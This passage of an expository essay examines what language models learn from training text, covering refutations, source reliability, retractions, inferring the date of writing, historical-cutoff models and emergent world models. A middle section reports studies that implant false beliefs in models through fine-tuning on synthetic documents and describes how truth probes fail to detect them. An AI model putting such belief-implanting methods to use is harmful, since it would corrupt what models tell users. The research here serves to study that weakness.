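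In these examples, the claim and its correction are in the same document. Often, though, a claim appears in many forum posts and its refutation on a few fact-checking pages. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. Training therefore never directly requires a model to decide which document is right. Predicting the reply to the beginner rewards finding the bug, but when the claim and its refutation are in separate documents, a model can lower its loss just by telling the sources apart, as with the forum and the textbook.

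Refutations also repeat the claim they refute. Training on "It is false that antibiotics kill viruses" raises the probability of "kill viruses" after the words "It is false that antibiotics". In an ideal predictor, this would not affect predictions after "antibiotics" in other texts. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so some of the change may carry over.

A fact-check that explains its verdict gives a model more to learn from than a bare label, because the explanation contains the correct information. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which corrections also had a weaker effect on people when they only labeled a claim as incorrect.

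### Learning which sources to trust

A model could handle conflicting documents better if it learned more from sources that had proved reliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether Pythia-2.8B learns this way in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In facts about 4,000 famous people, they replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about these strings, such as the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

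The training text also contained definitions that linked a string to a name. Each began with one of two tags, which represented two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers in the training text, and those with the second tag never did.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new strings. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about a string if its definition had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed what the model learned from the second. The loss in the second stage did not reward this difference, since the training data contained no questions and the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well.

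The effect was small. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it disappeared when the tags did not predict which definitions were consistent with the answers. In one puzzling exception, when the researchers asked for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers have no conclusive explanation for the effect as a whole.

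*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as a model inferring a hidden hypothesis about whether a source is reliable. But a source counts as reliable here if it agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in the same way if enough other text seems to support them.

Models can also fail to discount a source when the prompt describes it as unreliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice exam questions with a prediction of the answer and a statement of how often the predictor was right. Both models shifted substantially toward the predicted answer even when the predictor was said to be right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, or 0% of the time, which means the prediction must be wrong. They shifted more when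 the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied what models absorb from whole collections of documents. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as that golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

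The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in related tasks. For example, the researchers tested the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F by asking for code for a smart oven. The models usually kept to a claim while a second model argued against it for four turns. Telling them that they had been fine-tuned on false information made little difference. Longer reasoning did not help either, and a reasoning model gave up the false claim in at most 10% of its attempts.

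Absurd claims were harder to implant. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that contained it. Implanting worked better when the original model assigned the false answer a higher probability. This suggests that what a model has learned from other text offers some protection against a false claim, but mainly when the claim conflicts with a lot of it.

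The researchers also trained truth probes on general-knowledge questions. For most of the implanted claims, the probes classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. Putting a false claim in the prompt had a similar effect, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probes therefore seem to respond at least partly to what the current text supports.

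In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including in domains they were not trained on. But they failed on all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five sets of claims about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false claims, since the difference could come from quirks of the synthetic documents.

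### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues then added a notice to the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In one version, the notice also identified which parts were false. The notices weakened the models' belief in the absurd claims, but the models believed the more plausible ones almost as strongly as before, even though they easily recognized the documents as false when asked.

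An ideal predictor would learn to predict the claim after such a notice and leave its other predictions unchanged. But the fine-tuning did little to reward leaving them unchanged, because every document about the subject carried the notice and supported the claim.

Another version did prevent the model from absorbing the claims. The researchers trained the model on chats in which a system prompt stated that the claim was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, though they did not test this directly.

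Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found a similar weakness with plain negation. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned a model on definitions stating either that a string was a certain person or that it was not. The model was better at naming the person after positive definitions than after negative ones, but it was no better at answering questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived.

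None of this shows that models absorb false claims from real fact-checks. In each of Slocum and colleagues' documents, the text after the notice supports the claim, whereas a fact-check argues against it and usually states the truth. A better test would train models on many realistic refutations of a claim they had never seen.

The researchers also attributed the documents' claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the choice made no difference. This is consistent with the results on reliable tags, because none of the versions used sources with a poor reputation.

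Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept any claim in a special tag. During fine-tuning, each synthetic document followed a tag containing a claim that the document supported, so the tag reliably predicted the text after it. After fine-tuning on 10,000 claims, Qwen3-8B acted on new claims without attributing them to the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, the fine-tuned model abandoned claims more often than models with individually implanted claims.

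The same experiment provides some evidence that a model's activations can reflect an error before anyone points it out. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the model's middle layers into words. When the original model processed text that relied on a false claim from its prompt, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the translations much more often than when the prompt contained no claim. In the fine-tuned model, these words appeared no more often for false claims than for true ones. A critic might use the same words, so activations like these could help predict a correction. But the original model was already a chat model, so this sensitivity may come partly from post-training.

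### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, but copies without the notice can remain in circulation. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had all received a lot of attention online, and the journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%.

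The models were not just guessing. When Thelwall gave them the full text of papers that had not been retracted, they wrongly claimed a retraction in only 0.11% of their usable answers. All three also identified the same 14 retracted papers. If their answers were independent, the expected overlap would be only 0.5 papers.

The models did much better when the text contained the correction. Three papers in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models recognized this in eight of nine cases. When they wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that the title and abstract gave no sign of it. They may have learned about the retractions in training but not used that information, so the low scores don't prove that they lacked it.

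Training also does little to reward learning which papers have been retracted. For 2024, *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted 1,657 retracted papers in the Scopus database, compared with 3,035,375 published. At that rate, knowing whether a paper has been retracted can reduce a predictor's loss by less than 0.01 bits per paper on average. The reduction would be larger for text about a famous retraction, where the fact is more likely to come up.

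Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, they often made up the reason. Gemma 3 attributed a journal's retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and problems with reproducibility, which are common reasons in retraction notices. According to the actual notice, the paper did not accurately describe its measurements, its data processing or the origin of its materials, and there were concerns about the reliability of its electrical resistance data.

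Thelwall also tested whether the models could find the errors themselves, by asking them whether papers from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods. Depending on the journal and the model, the answer was yes for 58% to over 99% of the papers that got a usable answer. Thelwall checked 30 papers by hand and found that some of the supposed errors did not exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two had a plausible error, and both were too complex for him to be sure.

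## Outdated claims and the date of writing

Papers retracted for errors were usually wrong from the start, but much more text was right when written and has since become false. An astronomy textbook from 1925 lists eight planets, one from 1990 lists nine, and one from 2010 lists eight again, because astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930 and reclassified it in 2006. A predictor that always uses the current count does badly on the 1990 textbook, and one that has learned only how often authors write "eight" and "nine" has to split its probability between them on all three.

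To predict text with outdated claims well, a model needs information about both what the world was like when the text was written and what its author could have known then. These can differ. For example, Pluto was orbiting the sun in 1925, but an author writing that year could not have listed it among the planets because it was not discovered until 1930.

### Guessing the date

Most prefixes don't state when the author was writing. The date t is then a latent variable, and an ideal predictor averages over it:

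P(next | prefix) = Σ_t P(t | prefix) × P(next | t, prefix)

Suppose a model is predicting the name that follows "the prime minister" in a British news article. In an invented corpus, 40% of such articles date from Theresa May's time in office (2016–2019), 40% from Boris Johnson's (2019–2022) and 20% from Rishi Sunak's (2022–2024). The example omits Liz Truss, who resigned after a few weeks. If the articles always name whoever was in office, a model that predicts each name at its overall frequency averages a loss of 1.52 bits on the name. A model that gives 98% to Sunak, the most recent of the three, and 1% to each of the others averages 5.32 bits.

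If the word "lockdown" appeared earlier in the article, Bayes' rule changes the probable date:

| Prime minister | Share of all articles | How many of these mention a lockdown | Probability after reading "lockdown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| Johnson | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Sunak | 20% | 5% | 7% |

In articles that contain the word, guessing the date this way lowers the average loss on the name from 1.40 to 0.57 bits. The guess helps only when combined with a record of who held office when. That record describes the world, but a model can compile it from the articles alone, because their authors agreed with each other and were right.

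### Hindsight

Developers usually train models on text from many periods, so a model learns both what people expected and how events turned out. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* calls this a fundamental limitation for historical research because commercial models cannot unlearn what happened later.

In late June 2019, Johnson and Jeremy Hunt were competing to succeed May. Suppose that 80% of the writers who named a likely winner at the time named Johnson. Johnson did win, but a predictor that uses this knowledge when predicting what those writers said, and gives him a 99% probability, does worse than one that gives each candidate 50%. Overconfidence had the same effect with the authors who were right 80% of the time.

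The result in July could not have influenced what people wrote in June. But winners have often been the favorites, so a predictor that doesn't know what people thought in June can treat the result as weak evidence of it and raise the probability it gives Johnson from 50% toward 80%. Later text can also reveal something that was already true but hidden. The newspaper's update about the Spanish factory came after the finance director's letter, but it revealed the loss that had led her to write "Adjusted".

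### Whether models represent dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) found linear representations of time in the activations of Llama-2 models for historical figures, artworks and news headlines, as well as individual "time neurons". But the dates represented are mostly those of a text's subject, which can differ from the date of writing. A text about Napoleon, for example, could have been written in any year since his birth.

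Verb tense is more closely tied to the date of writing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models prompts of the form "In 1960 there", using every year from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present or future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the past tense was less probable. On average, it was within 0.85 years of the end of the model's training data. In OLMo2-7B, an open model, they found a single direction in the activations that carries this information. When they replaced its value with the value from a prompt about another year, the verb tense changed to match.

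The year a base model explicitly gives is much less reliable. Two versions of OLMo2 trained on data up to 2023 completed prompts such as "Story: The year is" with years that averaged 2011 for one version and 2016 for the other. After fine-tuning on instructions and answers, both gave 2023.

An ideal predictor that accepts a date in the prefix would use that date to predict every later word. van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo2 model on prompts that state the current year, then tested it with 351 different years. The model stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Some of the years were implausible, such as 2223, but the model also failed for 2005 and 2008. The best of the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B, got the tenses right for 53.3% of the years.

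Style also reveals when a text was written. For *Chronologic*, a test of how well models can write like people from 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to date passages by their style. They asked models to answer questions as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would. On average, the classifier dated GPT-4o's answers 79 years too late and GPT-6 Astra's 4 years too late, though errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. The answers also tended to be caricatures, with too many "thees" and "thous".

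Recent models use the stated context. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each question with another question's context, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on questions that required it to write a passage.

### The year that models answer from

If a question doesn't mention a date, a model has to answer it as of some year. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed roughly five or more times since 2000, and compared models' answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama-2's training data ended in September 2022, but its answers fit 2019 best.

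The model had learned at least some of the later facts. Fine-tuning it on answers from 2022, without mentioning the year, raised its score for 2022 by up to 62% on questions it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 multiplied its score for that year by 2.8. The researchers chose training questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, so that it would learn which year to use more than it learned new facts.

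An ideal predictor would lag too. Suppose a corpus covers 2013 to 2022 evenly, and an office changed hands at the start of 2021. Eight of the ten years of text name the previous holder, so an ideal predictor with no clue to the date would give that person a probability of 80%. The lag grows if people have not yet written much about recent years, which Zhao and colleagues suspect partly explains their result. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, add that a model's effective cutoff often differs greatly from the reported one and varies between the sources in its training data.

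This would also explain why verb tense lags less than facts do. The method in *Dated Data* finds which dated version of a set of documents a model predicts best. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ended in December 2023, and got May 2019, whereas verb tense gave 2022. People rarely write "In 2022 there was" before the year is over, so tense shows when the training text ends, while the best-predicted version of a document depends on when most of the text was written.

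The 2026 paper *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. It looked at cases where a model preferred the former holder even though it could produce the new one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the new holder in 61% to 81% of these cases, and replacing the activations at a single layer changed the answer in 72% to 85%.

The preference persists in recent commercial models. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned about the reform. They asked these 20 which province various old addresses belonged to. When the question had no date, 14 models gave only the new province 11% of the time or less, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so about half the time. When the question began with "as of"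 and a recent month, six models gave only the new province every time, and most of the others did so much more often than before.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to this. An address that includes a district looks as if it was written before July 2025, so a model that infers the date from the prefix would answer from the old map. Phan and Nguyen also asked which province the area of a former province, such as Bình Dương, belongs to. Hardly anyone would have asked that before the merger. Although the question included no date, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province for each of the 29 provinces that had been absorbed into a province with a different name.

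The old province is the wrong answer for someone asking today. Stating today's date in the system prompt, which developers use for general instructions, often didn't help. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. Putting a date in the question worked better for most models.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a historical cutoff. If the filtering worked, such a model cannot have learned about later events from its training data. The largest described here is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters, on text published between 1700 and 1913 (*A Language Model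 from 1913*).

These models reproduce the knowledge of their period, including its gaps. According to its model card, GPT-1905 has information about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's electron theory but none about special relativity or the photon. GPT-1914, a smaller model in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), continued a technical passage with advice on exposing collodion and gelatine photographic plates. It matched the style of the period better than a modern model, though its text was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

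A model with a 1913 cutoff does not answer like a person in 1913, however. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century, so an undated question may get an answer that was already outdated in 1913. On *Chronologic*, talkie's base model erred in the other direction, with answers that sounded an average of 30 years too modern for the dates requested. Underwood and colleagues think this is because talkie's training data probably contains more text from its later decades. In both cases, as in modern models, the default period depends on when most of the training text was written.

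Training only on old text helps a model predict old text. Underwood and colleagues gave models a context and date, then compared the probability each model assigned to a genuine answer with those it assigned to several wrong or anachronistic ones. On fill-in questions, base talkie favored the genuine answer 39.5% of the time. A model with the same architecture but trained on web text did so 18.2% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so 10.8% of the time. The modern models seem to have adjusted too little to the stated date. However, language models wrote many of the wrong answers, which may have made those answers unusually easy for modern models to predict.

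### Whether old models anticipate later events

Levine and colleagues measured the loss of the historical model talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of other historical models, while the loss of a modern Llama model stayed nearly flat. Later events are harder for these historical models to predict, but unfamiliar names and words could account for part of the rise.

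A harder test is whether a model can make a discovery that nobody had made when its training text ended. Levine and colleagues propose testing talkie on Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 xerography patent, but they report no results. They found that models trained on pre-1931 text could solve a few programming problems after seeing examples in Python. Talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, so they show that the models have some ability to generalize from a prompt, but they don't show that the models can anticipate an invention.

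Anyone claiming success on such a test would also have to rule out leaked text as the explanation. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913. The library catalog could list a volume under the year its series started, so later volumes passed the filter.

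They also asked the models about 1,744 events from before and after each cutoff. The strict score required the right year and some information not in the question, while the relaxed score required only the information.

| Model, after instruction tuning | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events recalled, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
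| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are only partial evidence against leaks. TypewriterLM could recall few of the events its training data was supposed to cover, so the data may also include many later events that it cannot recall. Talkie's strict score was zero even though later text is known to have leaked into its training data.

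### Forecasting past the cutoff

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a modern model by asking about events that happened after its training data ended. Nobody who wrote its training text knew the outcomes, so the model can't have learned them from any author's beliefs.

A correct forecast may still come from modeling authors. A model whose data ended in June 2019 could have predicted Johnson's victory just by repeating what most commentators expected. A model's forecasts would need to be more accurate than the polls, betting odds and expert predictions available before the cutoff to show that it had worked out more about the world than the people who wrote its training text.

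Next-token training rewards forecasting only to a limited extent. The first time a model encounters an election result in training, it has to predict the result from what it has learned so far. After that, recalling the result is easier than forecasting it. Because developers mix text from different years, the model may also be trained on reports of the result before anything written during the campaign.

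A model's knowledge cutoff is often uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and that a system prompt can reveal newer information. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because they learned from newer text in later stages of training. A model that seems to forecast an event may therefore have read about it. The release date is a safer limit on what the model could have known, as long as nobody has since updated the system prompt or given the model access to a search engine.

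Chat models can also make forecasting ability look worse than it is. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' accuracy on questions about notable events was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 to 2025. Most of the models also refused to answer questions about the later events much more often. A refusal doesn't show what probabilities the base model would give to the possible outcomes.

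## Text written by measurements, programs and events

World-written text is text whose content depends on a measurement, a computation or an event without anyone needing to form a belief about it. For example, when an electronic thermometer prints the temperature every hour, the air warms the sensor and the sensor determines the digits. An election result, by contrast, gets into a news report because a reporter learns of it and believes it.

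In the forum example, the fact dropped out of the formula for the next token once the predictor knew the author's state. Here the author's state drops out instead:

P(next | w, a, prefix) = P(next | w, prefix)

Information about the world can then lower the loss even for a predictor that knows everything about the people involved. Few kinds of text fit this perfectly, because people still decide what to record and how:

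| Text | What determines it | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| A program's output | The code and its input | Which outputs they publish |
| A temperature log | The air and the sensor | Where they put the sensor |
| A football score | The match | The referee's decisions |
| A table of share prices | Trades | The traders' beliefs, which the prices reflect |
| A DNA sequence | The sample and the machine | Which organisms they study |
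| The results section of a paper | The experiment | Which results they report |

### A program and its output

Suppose a tutorial contains this Python program:

```
x = 7
for i in range(5):
    x = (3 * x + 2) % 10
print(x)
```

The "% 10" keeps only the last digit, so x starts at 7 and becomes 3, 1, 5, 7 and 3. The author miscounts and writes "This prints 1", then runs the program and pastes in the output, which is 3. The author's mistaken belief affects only the sentence, because the program produced the output.

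A predictor that has learned only that the output is a single digit has a loss of 3.3 bits. Learning that this rule always turns odd numbers into odd numbers reduces the loss to 2.3 bits, and modeling the whole process by tracing the loop reduces it to zero.

If the loop ran a million times, an ideal predictor would still have a loss of zero. A real model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it could not go through a million steps before predicting the output. It could find another shortcut here, because the values repeat every four steps, which makes the answer 7. But some programs have no known shortcut. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that turns any text into 64 random-looking digits, each with 16 possible values. If a program applies it a million times, a model that cannot carry out the steps has a loss of 4 bits per digit, or 256 bits for the whole output,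 even though nothing about the output is random.

Writing down the intermediate steps makes a long calculation easier to predict. An execution trace does this for a program by listing each line it runs and the values of its variables at that point. Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters, learned from such traces. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), they came from over 120 million functions, 21,000 executable copies of software projects and 262,000 solutions to programming contests.

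In *CWM* (2025), the model correctly predicted the outputs of functions in a test called CruxEval about 67% of the time when it answered directly. Its accuracy rose to 88% when it first wrote out the full trace, which took an average of 497 tokens, and to 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took 1,164. The improvement from writing out traces suggests that the direct answers were often wrong because the model had too few tokens to work out the result, rather than because it hadn't learned the rules of Python. These results don't show what a model learns from ordinary web text, which contains many programs but few complete traces. But developers can produce as many traces as they like by running programs.

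### A tide gauge

A tide table for next year is also the output of a program, because its publisher calculates it from the regular motions of the moon and sun. A tide gauge measures the actual height of the water, which depends on the weather too, so its log contains some noise that no calculation can remove.

Suppose a gauge records the height in whole centimeters. If a predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ centimeters, its loss is about log₂(4.13σ) bits per reading, so halving the error saves one bit. With invented figures for the errors, four predictors compare as follows:

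| What the predictor uses | Standard deviation of its errors (cm) | Loss per reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The usual range of heights | 100 | 8.7 |
| The reading from one tidal cycle earlier | 20 | 6.4 |
| The motions of the moon and sun | 10 | 5.4 |
| The moon, the sun, the wind and the air pressure | 2 | 3.0 |

The remaining 3 bits come from waves and the instrument, so a better model of the ocean would not reduce them. Next week's wind also cannot be known in advance, so a predictor's loss on that week's readings will be closer to 5.4 bits.

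The second predictor achieves about two fifths of the possible reduction in loss by copying an earlier number. It relies only on the fact that the heights nearly repeat after 12 hours and 25 minutes, and needs no information about the moon. Low loss on a table is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the process that produced the numbers.

### Boards recovered from lists of moves

Researchers can test this directly with games, because they know exactly what process produced the text. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change color. A record of a game lists only the squares where the players moved. To work out which moves are legal, a reader has to reconstruct the colors of the discs, which the record never mentions.

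In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the records of 20 million Othello games. A computer had chosen every move at random from the legal ones, so the records reflected the rules of the game and nobody's beliefs or strategy. The network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because the error rate on all games was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

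Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probes, which were small neural networks, got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. Simpler probes that used weighted sums got more than 20% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a weighted sum is enough if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white".

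The researchers also tested whether the network uses this information. They changed its activations until the probe reported a different color for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, but would have averaged 2.68 if the network had ignored the change. The method worked equally well for boards that cannot occur in a legal game. This is strong evidence that next-token training can produce a model of something the text never describes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model and also found support for this conclusion.

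The network also gives some probability to moves other than its top choice, including illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the same kind of network gives to all illegal moves. The total rises during the game and reaches an average of 7.1% at move 58. This adds only about 0.1 bits to the loss on that move, so training does little to correct it.

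### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a model that predicts directions well has learned the map behind them. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them as lists of directions, such as "east, north, north". One set of routes followed the shortest path, another the shortest path with simulated traffic, and a third wandered at random. They trained transformers on each set and applied several tests:

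| Training routes | Most probable turn is legal | Probe identifies the current intersection | Model passes the same-place test | Routes completed when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | Almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first two tests are similar to those used for Othello, and all three models did well on them. For the same-place test, the researchers chose two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. Both routes therefore have the same possible continuations, but the models often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other.

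Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes the models generated. The map from the model trained on random routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

A model can choose legal moves in a game without representing the game's state. In one invented game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

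The failures after detours have a partly different explanation. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a model could predict such routes perfectly without being able to recover from one. The training loss did not reward the first two models for learning the rest of the map. It gave the model trained on random routes more reward for doing so, and that model's directions remained valid even after many detours. That model was also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the model trained on shortest paths, so the kind of route may not be the only reason for the difference.

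The Othello comparison has the same problem. Vafa and colleagues found that Li and colleagues' network passed the same-place test 98% of the time when trained on random games and almost never when trained on championship games. But the championship training set had only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million in the random one.

Later work has found similar gaps in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on game records. Those with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. They then had each model play against a program that made only legal moves, but chose the ones most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A model given ordinary next-token training on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of these contests. A model trained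 on 16 million human games did so in under 40%, but in 86% when the contest started after 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity could also read the board from their models with probes, but this information seemed to have little effect on the models' moves. When a model trained on many games made an illegal move, the probe often still showed the board correctly. This conflicts with the Othello result, though perhaps only in part, because they placed their probes at the last layer and the models may have used board information in earlier layers.

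*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with several training objectives. Every model passed the test of legal turns, but one trained with a new objective had a more coherent map, closer to the real Manhattan. Next-token accuracy therefore could not show which model had the best map.

### Ellipses and forces

Text recording planetary orbits is closer to the tide gauge's text, because it consists of numbers that follow a physical law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different formula for each of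 five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include the distance between the planet and its sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the format of the data caused part of the problem. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens represented nearby values. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions the model could use. A linear probe could recover the gravitational force almost perfectly when the model could use only two past positions. When the model could use 100, the probe recovered the force less well but recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

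The model that used ellipses also made more accurate predictions, because using many past positions helps average out errors. Liu and colleagues regard it as a curve-fitter that missed the underlying law. But the elliptical orbit is also a fact about the world, which Johannes Kepler discovered decades before Isaac Newton explained it. Prediction rewards a model for representing whatever helps most with the next observation, which need not be the cause.

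### Predicting the results of experiments

A results section gives measurements as reported by the people who made them. Predicting the results of a new experiment is a form of forecasting, so researchers need to compare a model's predictions with experts' predictions.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested such predictions with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each question consists of two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, the original and one with altered results. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. The researchers counted the version with the lower loss per token as a language model's choice. The models did better than the experts, and further training on neuroscience papers improved their scores. The models were also right more often when the difference in loss between the two versions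 was large.

This is some evidence that a text predictor can combine many published findings into a better forecast than specialists make, but it does not show how the predictor does so. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. The patterns could be about the brain or about what neuroscientists tend to publish. An altered result might also fit less well with the rest of the abstract, which would help even a model that knows little about neuroscience.

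### How belief returns

Suppose a food supplement has no effect, but 5% of trials find a benefit by chance. Researchers publish all of these trials and only a tenth of the others. The share of published trials that report a benefit is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%. An ideal predictor of published results sections should assign a 34% probability to a reported benefit, even if it has inferred that the supplement does nothing. Getting this probability right for a new supplement requires information about both the supplement and researchers' publishing habits.

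People can also replace a measurement with a belief. On a stormy night, a harbor worker might stay indoors and copy the expected height from the tide table into the log. The storm has raised the water by 40 cm, but the entry reflects only what the worker thinks the height should have been. If the entry was probably copied, a predictor should leave out the extra 40 cm. Rounding has a milder effect. If the worker rounds every reading to the nearest 10 cm, the last digit is always zero, and predicting it depends on the worker's rounding habit, not on the state of the sea.

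Text recorded by an instrument can also differ from the facts. A thermometer in direct sunlight may show 30°C when the air is at 25°C, and an ideal predictor of its log should predict 30°C. The thermometer is then like an author who makes predictable mistakes. A model that uses such logs to learn about the weather has to separate the air temperature from the thermometer's error, as Dawid and Skene's method separates the true answer from each observer's errors.

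### Tables and sentences about the same subject

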